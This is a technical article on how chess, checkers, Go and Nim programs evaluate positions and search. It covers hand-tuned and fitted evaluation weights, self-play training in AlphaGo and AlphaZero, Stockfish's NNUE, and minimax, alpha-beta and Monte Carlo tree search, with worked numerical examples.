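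In 1959, Samuel reported that a checkers program could learn to beat the person who wrote it after 8 to 10 hours of play. This was remarkable for the time, though beating the programmer was not a very demanding standard. Checkers programs reached championship level only in the 1990s.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue took hand-written evaluation about as far as anyone has taken it. Its evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features, according to *Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine. They tried to include every evaluation idea in the chess books and added terms for known weaknesses of computer play.

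The number is large partly because the simplest features were of the form "this piece on this square", and six kinds of piece on 64 squares make 384 such features for each side. More elaborate features dealt with pins, trapped pieces, or pawns that shelter a king. Some values also changed during the search as pieces left the board, so that king safety mattered less when few attacking pieces remained.

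The machine ran all this in hardware, on 480 special chips that together examined about 200 million positions a second. Each chip first computed a fast evaluation from the pieces and their squares, then computed the slower features only when they could make a difference. The team set most of the weights by hand, with help from grandmasters.

### Fitting the weights to results

A programmer with a large collection of finished games can choose the weights that best predict how those games ended. Michael Buro did this for Othello in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995), using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. In tournaments between versions of his program, logistic regression did better than the two other statistical methods he tried.

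Chess programmers know a similar procedure as Texel tuning, after the engine Texel. Its author, Peter Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, described it in 2014. He took 64,000 fast games that his program had already played against its own earlier versions and extracted about 8.8 million positions. For a set of N positions, the error to minimise is

E = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − σ(qᵢ))², where σ(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kq/400)).

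Rᵢ is the result of the game that position i came from, counted as 1 if White won, ½ for a draw and 0 if Black won. The evaluation qᵢ is measured in centipawns after a short search to settle captures. The function σ converts qᵢ into an expected score. With K = 1, σ is the Elo formula with the evaluation in place of the rating difference. Österlund chose K = 1.13 to fit his initial evaluation and then kept it fixed.

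The simplest way to reduce E is to change one weight by one unit, recompute E over all the positions, and keep the change if E has fallen. If it hasn't, the tuner tries one unit in the other direction. It cycles through all the weights this way until no single change reduces E.

Here is one such update with three made-up positions, K = 1, and a larger step to make the effect visible. The weight is the bonus for having both bishops. It starts at 0, and the tuner tries 50 centipawns.

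| Who has both bishops | Other terms | Result | Prediction, bonus 0 | Squared error | Prediction, bonus 50 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.184 |
| White | +50 | ½ | 0.571 | 0.005 | 0.640 | 0.020 |
| Black | +50 | ½ | 0.571 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Average | | | | 0.087 | | 0.068 |

The prediction for the second position gets worse, but the average error falls, so the tuner keeps the bonus.

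Österlund could fit about 400 weights in six hours on a 16-core computer. He guessed that tuning that many through matches would take at least ten years. The tuned weights added almost 100 Elo points to Texel in total, though he acknowledged that his old weights might have been bad. The largest single gain, 39 points, came from restoring positions he had discarded as noise because the quick evaluation disagreed strongly with the search from the actual game. He had expected this change to make the program worse. His explanation was that the program evaluates such positions all the time in real games, so its evaluations of them have to be right on average.

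Fitting all the weights together also corrects for overlaps such as Schröder's, because the tuner can lower one term to compensate for another. But it can only set weights for the features it has, and some of the weights it found for Texel were strange. A white queen on b7 in the middlegame received a penalty of 128 centipawns. Österlund suspected, without having checked, that a queen usually arrives there by taking a "poisoned" pawn, after which the opponent wins a pawn back. The tuner had no feature for poisoned pawns, so it penalised the square, even for a queen that goes there for a good reason.

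Österlund worried more that a feature may be common in won games without helping to win them. A program that rewards the feature will play for it anyway. Like Stockfish's scale, the tuned weights also reflect the results of particular players, so they depend on how well the program plays. Österlund's example was the ending of king, bishop and knight against king, which is normally a win but a difficult one. If a program can't win it, all its games with that ending are draws, and tuning teaches it to score the ending as a draw.

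Österlund's method is not quite logistic regression because it uses squared error. Álvaro Begué, whose suggestion in the same thread Österlund was answering, pointed out that cross-entropy is the more standard choice. Its penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the actual result. If the program gave the actual winner a 1% chance, the penalty is about 4.6, while the squared error can never exceed 1. Begué wondered whether using cross-entropy would produce very different weights.

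### Why this failed in Go

Samuel listed the properties a game needs for his kind of learning. One was an intermediate goal that is known to help a player win. In checkers and chess, having more pieces is such a goal. A captured piece leaves the board at once, so a simple count is always up to date, and the side with more pieces is usually winning.

No evaluation as simple as counting pieces works in Go. Players take turns placing identical stones, which never move, so at any time both sides have placed nearly the same number. Captures can change the count, but good players often sacrifice stones. A player wins by surrounding more of the board, and for much of the game neither side has firmly surrounded much of it.

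A game of Go ends with a count of points, and a program could try to make that count early. It would have to know which groups of stones are alive, meaning that the opponent can't capture them, and which are dead. Dead stones may stay on the board until the end of the game, and they look just like living ones. Suppose Black has a group of ten stones. Under Chinese rules, the ten points they stand on count for Black if the group lives and for White if it dies. Misjudging the group therefore changes the margin by 20 points, not counting the empty points around it, and strong players often win by less than that.

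In Go, a group's survival can depend on a long sequence of exact moves, sometimes on a single stone across the board. Chess programmers could leave most questions of that kind to the search and use a crude count at the end, but Go programmers needed the answers to make the count. They wrote evaluations with separate routines for eyes, connections and influence, but the programs stayed at a weak amateur level for decades. The programs began to improve quickly around 2006, when programmers largely gave up on such rules and evaluated positions by playing random games from them, much as Abramson had proposed for Othello.

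### The end of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation, which its developers call "classical", for three years after adopting a neural network in 2020. They had hoped the old code might supply the network with useful inputs or help the search, but they deleted it in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their reasons. The code was "probably the best of its class", but it made up about a quarter of the program and had become unimportant to how well Stockfish played. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of the project's documentation.

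In its last years in Stockfish, the hand-written evaluation was used only when one side was so far ahead in material that accuracy hardly mattered, because it was faster than the network. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points. The developers accepted the loss and suggested that a smaller, faster network might replace it. Version 16.1, the first release without any hand-written evaluation, includes such a network, according to Stockfish's release notes.

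People still choose the evaluation's inputs. According to the Stockfish project, the network in version 18 has extra inputs that describe threats. The developers chose to include them, and training determines how much they affect the evaluation.

### What a piece is worth in a particular position

With a strong engine one can ask how far fixed piece values were ever right. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, defined the value of a piece x in a position P as

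v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x),

where E is Stockfish 17's evaluation after a search. They computed about 12 million such values from grandmaster games played in 2023. Then they trained one set of networks to predict the value from the piece's type, colour and square alone, which is the information in a piece-square table, and another set that also received the arrangement of the whole board.

The best network without the board as input was off by 78 centipawns on average, and the best one with it was off by 65. This modest improvement probably understates how much the rest of the board matters. The true figures come from the whole position, so a better network should get closer to them, and the input to this one didn't include whose turn it was. Predictions for individual pieces can differ much more. For a black bishop on g7, the network without the board always predicted 539 centipawns. The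 network with the board predicted 453 for a bishop stuck behind a solid chain of white pawns, and 950 for one that was helping to attack White's position.

Averages over many positions, measured in pawns, can be compared with older systems. One such average comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing itself.

| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
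| Kaufman, 2022 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero, 2020 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The values for the knight and bishop are close to Kaufman's, but telling a player that a queen is worth five pawns would be absurd. Tang and colleagues suspect that the low figure comes from Stockfish's newer scale, which ties evaluations to the chance of winning. A side that has lost a knight is usually losing already, so losing a queen instead can't make its chances much worse. The change of scale can't be the whole explanation, since it mostly divides large and small evaluations by the same number. The network's training more likely explains why evaluations level off as the losses get larger.

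The definition also treats each piece separately, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the bishop endings above are scored by their true value instead of an engine's evaluation, so that a win is 1 and a draw is 0. In the won position, with the bishop on e3, removing either the bishop or the pawn makes the game a draw, so each is worth 1. Their values add up to 2, although a win is worth only 1. In the drawn position, with the bishop on e4, each is worth 0.

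## Training an evaluation on game results

Programmers can fit a neural network to game results much as Österlund fitted the weights in Texel. Texel had about 400 weights for features that people had chosen. A network may have millions of weights, and because its input is little more than the placement of the pieces, it has to learn its own features during training.

A result comes only at the end of a game, and it doesn't show which of the earlier positions were good. Training methods differ mainly in how they turn that one result into a target for every position.

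### Temporal-difference learning

One method compares each prediction with the next. If a program gives White a 50% chance of winning and, one move later, a 60% chance, the second figure is probably better, because it takes one more move into account. The program therefore shifts the first prediction slightly toward the second:

new V(s) = V(s) + α · [V(s′) − V(s)].

In this update rule, called temporal-difference learning, s is a position, s′ is the next one, V is the predicted chance of winning, and α is a small step size. At the last position, the actual result replaces V(s′). A program that uses a neural network can't change one prediction directly, so it adjusts the weights to move the prediction in the direction of the update.

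Suppose White wins a game in which the program made three predictions, and α is 0.1:

| Position | Prediction | Shifted toward the next prediction | Shifted toward the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Training on the result raises the estimate for the second position because White won, while training on the next prediction lowers it because White's chances looked worse a move later. The result is a fact about the game, but it is a noisy label, since a late blunder can change it for every earlier position. The next prediction varies less from game to game, but any error in it spreads to the position before. Richard Sutton, who analysed training on the next prediction in 1988, also described ways to blend the two targets.

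Samuel's checkers program already used a form of this idea when it adjusted its quick score toward its full-search score. The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It played against itself, chose the moves that led to the positions its network rated highest, and adjusted the network after each move. After hundreds of thousands of games, and over a million for later versions, it played nearly as well as the best human players. Backgammon suited the method because the dice kept leading the program into new positions.

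Go was much harder. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, mentions two programs trained this way. NeuroGo used a network designed around Go concepts such as territory, and RLGO gave a weight to every possible 3×3 pattern of stones. Both reached only a weak amateur level.

### AlphaGo's value network

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team trained its evaluation. They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time, and then improved it by self-play. Finally, they trained a separate value network to predict who would win if two copies of the improved policy network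 played on from a given position.

AlphaGo's developers would have preferred to predict the true value, but they had no examples of perfect play. The value network therefore estimates the expected result of a game between two particular players, as evaluations on Stockfish's scale do. It is also a fast substitute for playing games out. Averaging the results of 100 games played by the improved policy network was only slightly more accurate and took 15,000 times as much computation.

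Silver and colleagues' first attempt to train the value network failed because the network could memorise the results of individual games. They had used every position from each human game and labelled it with that game's result, so successive positions differed by a single stone but had the same label. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

The number of positions was misleading because, at about 150 moves a game, 30 million positions come from only 200,000 games and so contain only 200,000 separate results. A large network can memorize that many. Österlund's positions came from even fewer games, but his few hundred weights could not have memorized the results.

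The remedy was to generate 30 million new self-play games and take one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap between the two had almost disappeared, which is better evidence that the remedy worked than the fall in error from 0.37 to 0.234. The 0.37 comes from human games, and self-play games may be easier to predict.

Taking a single position from each game is wasteful, and later programs went back to using many positions per game. They reduce the risk of memorization by mixing positions from many games and continually adding new games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small modern system that keeps up to 20 million positions and uses each new one about four times in training.

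### The AlphaZero cycle

AlphaGo's training began with human games and used a different procedure for each network. AlphaZero replaced all this with one network and one repeated cycle. The network has two outputs, a value v between −1 and +1 and a list of move probabilities p. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same cycle for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess):

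1. Give the network random weights.
2. Let the program play games against itself, choosing each move with a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the network. Record the share of visits that each move received in the search. These shares are called π.
3. When a game ends, score it by the rules: z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Store every position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.
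4. Draw stored positions at random and adjust the weights so that v gets closer to z and p gets closer to π.
5. Play new games with the adjusted network, and repeat.

If White wins a game, every position with White to move gets the label +1 and every position with Black to move gets −1, including positions where the eventual loser was winning. AlphaZero's training adjusted the network 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time, for a total of nearly 2.9 billion training examples.

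A program that always played the move it rated best would keep producing similar games. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program on which AlphaZero was based, therefore chose each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited each option. It also added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

Some programs label games that were not played to the end. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it evaluated as clearly lost, which saved time but could mislabel a game it might have won. To measure this, it played a tenth of its games to the end without resigning, and it set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were mistaken. Braun's system stops very long games and labels them with a search's estimate of the final position.

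### The loss for one position

The weights change so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) · log p(m) + c · ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is a sum over the legal moves m and is smallest when p equals π. The third is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term discourages large weights, which makes memorization harder.

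Take a position with three legal moves. The network predicts v = 0.2, and the player to move goes on to win, so z = 1. The search prefers a different move from the network:

| Move | Network's p | Search's π | −π · log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.102 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.843 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | | | 1.175 |

The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the squares of the weights add up to 1,000, the third term is 0.1, and the loss is 0.64 + 1.175 + 0.1 = 1.915. Training would raise v and the probability of B, and lower the probability of A. The second term can't fall below 0.802, its value when p matches π exactly, because the search divided its visits among the moves.

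The value term trains v to estimate the expected result, because the average squared error is lowest when v equals the average result. If similar positions lead to a win (1) 70% of the time, a draw (0) 10% and a loss (−1) 20%, the best v is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, even for a position from a game that was won.

Because that single number doesn't show how likely a draw is, Braun's network predicts the chances of a win, draw and loss separately. It is trained with a cross-entropy penalty of the kind Begué suggested for Texel.

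Training v and p in the same network also helps the evaluation. A game provides only one result but a separate π for every move. In AlphaGo Zero, combining the two networks made move prediction slightly less accurate but reduced the error in v. Silver and colleagues attribute the lower error mainly to the shared layers, which had to produce features useful for both tasks.

### Why search results make better targets

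If the network's own p replaced π as the target, the second term would already be at its minimum and training would change nothing. The same would be true if v were its own target, so training needs targets that contain information the network's output lacks.

Search turns the network's move probabilities, p, into new probabilities, π, by looking at what happens after each move. The network may give a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. If the search finds a strong reply, later visits go to other moves, and π is lower than p for the capture. After training on many such positions, the network gives similar captures a lower probability before any search.

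Search makes a network play much stronger moves. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. Training searches are usually shorter than those in matches, so the advantage during training is smaller. In Braun's system, the finished network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 visits per move and 2,925 with 1,000. Its training games used 300 to 800 visits.

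Search improves the value labels too, because stronger players are more likely to win from a winning position. DeepMind had begun to use this before AlphaGo Zero, in the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They trained its value network on games the whole program played using search, then repeated the process several times with the improved program.

All the information about winning comes from finished games. At first the network's values are meaningless, but a search close to the end of a game reaches checkmates, whose results follow from the rules. The network learns to recognise positions just before such endings, and later searches can use its values to evaluate earlier positions. Tablebases are built backward in a similar way using exact values, but training relies on estimates at every step, and their errors are not guaranteed to shrink on the way back.

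### NNUE

AlphaZero's large network was slow to evaluate positions, so the program examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the Stockfish of the time examined 70 million. In 2020, Stockfish adopted NNUE, a kind of network designed to evaluate positions very quickly. Yu Nasu invented NNUE in 2018 for shogi programs.

In the first version of Stockfish's neural network, each input stood for a combination of one side's king square, another piece and that piece's square. With 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, there were 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. An input was 1 if its combination was on the board and 0 otherwise. At most 30 inputs were 1, since there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings. A second set of inputs described the same board in relation to the other king.

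Each input has a list of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the lists for all inputs that are 1. Most moves change only one or two of these inputs. The program can therefore keep the old total, subtract the list for the piece's old square and add the list for its new one. With lists of three made-up weights instead of 256, a knight's move from g1 to f3 looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
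|---|---|---|---|
| Old total | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Subtract knight on g1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Add knight on f3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| New total | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Computing the full total for 30 pieces takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. The update takes 512 additions and subtractions and gives exactly the same total. A capture needs 256 more subtractions to remove the captured piece. A king move changes every input tied to that king, so the program has to recompute that side's total from scratch. The remaining layers are small enough to run in full every time.

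Stockfish 18 added the threat inputs. According to the announcement of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers removed redundant threats and added inputs for pairs of pawns. They also dropped the small second network introduced in version 16.1, because it had played some positions less well.

### Where Stockfish's training targets come from

Stockfish's developers train its network to reproduce Leela's evaluations of positions instead of using the AlphaZero cycle. Leela's own large networks come from an AlphaZero-style cycle. The training data for Stockfish 18 contained over 100 billion positions. Version 19 used hundreds of billions, all rescored with the same strong Leela network to make the targets consistent.

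The project's training program can also mix in the result of the game that a position came from:

target = λ · (Leela's expected score) + (1 − λ) · (result).

If Leela's expected score is 0.70, the side to move lost the game, and λ is 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.525.

A single game result is a very noisy label, so another program's estimates can be better training labels when there are few games. Suppose a certain kind of position is won half the time and lost half the time, so its expected score is 0.50, and Leela always estimates it at 0.55. Averaging n results gives an expected squared error of 0.25/n, while Leela's squared error is 0.0025, so matching Leela's accuracy would take 100 games from positions of this kind. With more games, the average result would be more accurate than Leela, because the noise averages out while Leela's error stays the same however many positions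 it scores.

Stockfish's evaluation is therefore an indirect measure of winning. Its network approximates the evaluations of a Leela network, which in turn approximates the results of games that Leela played against itself. Those results match a position's true value only to the extent that Leela played well.

Some errors can pass through every step. Österlund feared one of these with the bishop and knight ending, where a program that fails to win a position learns to score it as drawn. Suppose White could win a certain type of position by an unusual sacrifice, but Leela's policy network gives the sacrifice almost no probability. Leela's games from there end in draws, its network learns to evaluate the position as even, and Stockfish's network learns the same mistake. More games of this kind would only reinforce it. Stockfish's search may still find the sacrifice during a game, since it examines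 many more positions, but the training target would stay wrong.

Stockfish's smaller network also makes errors of its own, because it can't reproduce every distinction that Leela's network makes. It may be even less accurate in strange positions that come up in a search but rarely appear in the training data.

The developers also play test games before they accept a new network, which is a more direct check on winning. These tests work well for errors that affect many games, but they can miss rare ones. An error that loses half a point in one game out of 10,000 lowers the average score by only 0.005 percentage points, and chance alone can easily shift the score by 0.1 percentage points in a test of 100,000 games.

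### Why self-play has trouble with Nim

A chess network that has learned only to count pieces predicts results better than chance, and training can improve it from there. Nim has no similarly useful incomplete evaluation for training to start from.

The difficulty is clearest when every pile has one match or none. The player to move then wins if the number of matches is odd. If one pile is hidden, the others give no information about who is winning, however many there are. A network that has learned to use all the piles but one therefore predicts the winner no better than one that has learned nothing. Deciding whether a count is odd or even is called computing its parity, and the general rule for Nim computes the parity of each column of binary digits.

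In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven piles. The five-pile game started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 matches, and the larger games added a pile of 11 and then one of 13. The network was an LSTM, a type designed to process sequences, and its input was the board written as a string of matches. The program used 50, 60 or 100 visits per move, depending on the number of piles. Because the true value of every Nim position is easy to compute, Zhou and Riis could check the network's evaluations directly.

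| Piles | Possible positions | Value network correct | Correct if every position is called a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

The last column isn't from the paper but follows from the rule for Nim. Lost positions are rare because every binary column must have an even number of 1s. In the five-pile game, only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. Zhou and Riis tested their network on all 3,840, so its 90% accuracy is no better than calling every position a win, and is weak evidence that the network had learned the game.

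For the larger games they sampled 10,000 positions and described 50% as random guessing. That would be right if half of the sampled positions were lost. If they sampled all positions equally, the network did much worse than a constant answer, but in either case it had not learned the rule.

The program's choice of moves is more convincing evidence. Three moves win at the start of the seven-pile game, but the policy network gave nearly equal probabilities to all the legal moves, and a search of more than four million visits failed to single out any of the three. In the five-pile game, the program identified the winning first move but badly misjudged a position with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move there is to take seven matches from the pile of nine. The policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight, and only about nine of the search's four million visits went to the right move.

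The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions generally rose during training, although in the seven-pile game it levelled off after about 420 rounds. The rating rose because the program was beating those earlier versions, which also didn't know the rule.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. In the five-pile game, the table chose the right move about twice as often as the policy network, which suggests that the policy network was limiting move choice. But the table's evaluations were about as accurate as the value network's, so the experiment doesn't show that the value network caused the evaluation errors.

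In the second game, each player owned certain piles and could take matches only from those. The same program learned to play it well within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy is always to take a single match, so the game is also far easier than Nim in other ways. The result mainly rules out a simple fault in the training program.

Noisy labels probably make matters worse. Early in training, both players move almost at random, so the winner of a game is weak evidence of who was winning earlier on. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), by the same two researchers, found that a modest share of wrong labels could reduce a network learning parity to guessing, even on strings of moderate length. The paper also explains that chess and Go programs mostly avoid the problem because a search can usually still find the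 best move in positions where parity matters.

In a chess position built to work like a small game of Nim, Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But its value network correctly rated the position after the winning move as very good, and the search chose that move after three visits.

The Nim experiments leave open whether self-play can learn the game. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't try every kind of network or setting, and that their networks were sensitive to the order of the piles, which doesn't matter in Nim. The program was also tiny by DeepMind's standards and ran its searches on eight processors. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the paper, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*.

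Riis's *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) argues that the obstacle applies to networks that receive only the current position and have a fixed limit on computing time. One of its three solutions is to give the network recent positions as well. In the online demonstration *NIM*, a network that receives one position stays near chance, while one that also receives the previous position can learn a simple rule for replying.

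Suppose the program has just left piles of 1, 4 and 5, which are balanced because every binary column has an even number of 1s. The opponent reduces the 5 to 3, changing 101 to 011, so the fours and twos digits change. The program can restore the balance by changing the same two digits in another pile, which turns 4 (100) into 2 (010) and leaves piles of 1, 2 and 3. It finds this winning move without counting any column, but only because the previous position was balanced. If the program starts from an arbitrary position or has made a mistake earlier, the opponent's last change isn't enough to determine what to play.

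## Searching ahead with an imperfect evaluation

Every evaluation function is sometimes wrong, whether people wrote it or a program learned it, so chess and Go programs rarely rely only on a static evaluation, an estimate made from the current position without looking ahead. They search some plies ahead and evaluate the positions they reach. It isn't obvious why this should help, since those evaluations are guesses too, and a search may combine millions of them.

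### Two plies of minimax

Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen, develop a bishop, or advance a pawn, and Black has three replies to each move. The evaluation mostly counts material.

| White's move | Static evaluation after the move | Evaluations after Black's replies | Backed-up value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes pawn | +1.0 | −8.0, +0.9, +1.1 | −8.0 |
| B: bishop move | +0.3 | +0.2, +0.4, +0.5 | +0.2 |
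| C: pawn move | +0.1 | −0.1, 0.0, +0.3 | −0.1 |

A program that looks one ply ahead plays move A, taking the pawn with its queen. Another black pawn protects that pawn, so Black can capture the queen in reply. A program that looks two plies ahead includes that reply in its search, gives move A a value of −8.0, and plays B instead.

The evaluation function is the same in both cases and still mostly counts pieces, but the search applies it after the exchange, when counting pieces gives a sensible answer. In *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (1988), Kaindl distinguished static evaluation, which measures what each side has now, from search, which determines what a side can force.

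### What alpha-beta saves

The program doesn't need all nine evaluations in the table. Suppose it examines B first and finds that White can get at least +0.2. It then turns to A, where the first reply gives −8.0. Black's other replies can't make A any better for White, so the program drops A at once. It drops C as soon as it evaluates the reply worth −0.1. It has evaluated five leaves and skipped four, and it ends up with the same move and the same backed-up value.

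This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after two numbers the program keeps during the search. Alpha is the value White can already be sure of, and beta is the value Black can limit White to.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program started with C, then took A and B, and always looked at Black's best reply last, it would have to evaluate all nine leaves. With b moves in every position and a search of d plies, the full tree has b^d leaves. With the best order, alpha-beta needs only

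b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For 30 moves and 6 plies, that reduces 729,000,000 leaves to 53,999. In the best case, a program can search about twice as deep with the same effort.

Plaat explains this minimum in *Research Re* (2024), an online edition of his thesis from the 1990s. To prove the value of a position, a program has to show that White can get at least that much, which requires examining one move for White at each turn and every reply for Black. It also has to show that White can't get more, which requires examining every move for White and one reply for Black. The two sets of lines share a single leaf, hence the −1. Real programs don't know the best move order before they search, so they guess it, for example by trying captures first and by starting with the move that looked best in a shallower search.

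### Monte Carlo tree search

In its plain form, alpha-beta searches every line that it can't rule out to the same depth. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its effort on promising moves. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) lists four steps, which the program repeats many times before each move:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until they lead to a position outside the tree.
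2. Expansion: add that position to the tree.
3. Simulation: estimate its value. Early Go programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game, while AlphaZero and Leela use a value network.
4. Backpropagation: include the estimate in the average of every position on the path.

The usual selection rule, which Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give in full, is to choose the move with the highest

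Q + c · √(ln N / n).

Q is the average of the estimates found below the move so far, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely visited. It shrinks as n grows and rises slowly as the program visits other moves. In theory c should be √2, but programmers tune it. When Black is to move, the program applies the same rule with the values reversed.

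Take the three moves again, with evaluations expressed as White's expected score and c = 0.5. The program visits each move once and gets 0.70 for the queen's capture, 0.55 for B and 0.40 for C. The next four visits go as follows:

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited | New estimate | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 0.92 | A | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 0.99 | B | 0.57 | 0.56 |
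| 6 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.03 | C | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.85 | B | 0.53 | 0.55 |

On the fourth visit, the program searches one ply below A and finds the capture of the queen, which lowers A's score. On the sixth, it returns to C because it has visited C only once, even though B has a much better average. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits or the best average.

AlphaZero also uses the probabilities from its policy network, in a rule usually called PUCT (*Minibal*, 2026). In its basic form, the bonus becomes c · p · √N / (1 + n), where p is the probability the network gives to the move. If the program has visited neither of two moves, one with p = 0.50 gets a bonus 50 times as large as one with p = 0.01. This saves many visits when the network is right, but it can also make the program miss a winning sacrifice to which the network gives almost no probability.

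### Averages and best replies

In minimax, the backed-up value of a position is the evaluation of a single leaf. In Monte Carlo tree search, it is an average over everything the program has visited below the position, including bad moves. After the fourth visit, the average for the queen's capture was 0.40, although Black's best reply made the capture worth only 0.10. The average moves toward 0.10 as more visits go to that reply. If nine of ten visits ended at 0.10, the average would be 0.16.

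A toy example in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows how large the gap can be. There is only one player. Going left ends the game with a value of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left is worth −3 and right is worth 2. The best plan is to go right twice. But suppose the program spends 501 visits on the first step to the right, one on the position itself (valued at 0) and 250 on each continuation. The average is then

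(0 − 3 × 250 + 2 × 250) / 501 ≈ −0.50,

and the program prefers the certain 1. An even split like this is what one gets before the search has learned anything. If 475 of the 500 visits went to the better continuation, the average would be 1.75 and the program would choose correctly.

The selection rule keeps shifting visits toward better moves. As Nguyen and Ramanujan recount, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that it finds the best move in the limit. This may take a long time, however. Other researchers argued that in chess the method tends to misjudge positions where the opponent has a short forced win, because a few decisive lines have little effect on an average over many harmless ones.

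In return, averaging reduces the effect of evaluation errors. If 100 leaves have independent errors of half a pawn, the error of their average is a twentieth of a pawn, whereas minimax uses the value of a single leaf, including all of its error.

### When errors are independent

By the early 1980s, programmers had good evidence that deeper minimax search makes a chess program stronger. Ken Thompson had let versions of his program Belle play each other, and each extra ply added about 250 Elo points. But when people tried to derive this result mathematically, they found that deeper search should make a program weaker.

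The simplest model has no draws and an evaluation that only distinguishes wins from losses. Suppose Black has two replies, and the evaluation misreads each of the resulting positions 10% of the time, independently of the other. Black is winning if at least one of the replies wins. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, work out how often a one-ply search misjudges the position:

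| Replies that truly win for Black | The search is wrong if the evaluation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | misreads at least one reply | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| One | misreads the winning reply and reads the losing one correctly | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both | misreads both | 0.1² = 1% |

Without search, the program would evaluate the position directly and be wrong 10% of the time. Looking ahead makes it wrong less often if Black has a winning reply, but more often if both replies lose, because mistaking either one for a win is enough to make the program misjudge the position.

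More replies make the search less reliable. If Black has 30 replies and they all lose, the program rates at least one as a win 96% of the time. If exactly one of the 30 wins, the program rates all 30 as losses only 0.5% of the time. It therefore rates the position as a win for Black in nearly every case, whether or not it is one, and the search loses most of the information in the evaluation.

Searching one ply deeper can correct this. Suppose Black has two losing replies, and after each of them White has two winning answers. A search that reaches those answers misjudges each reply only 1% of the time, and the original position 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% of the time. So whether a deep search is better than a shallow one depends on how the winning and losing positions are arranged in the tree.

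### Games in which deeper search is worse

Don Beal analysed a model of this kind in 1980, hoping to show that backing up evaluations reduces the chance of error. According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko in *Search Versus Knowledge*, he found that backed-up values were slightly less trustworthy than the evaluations themselves, and he called the result "disappointing".

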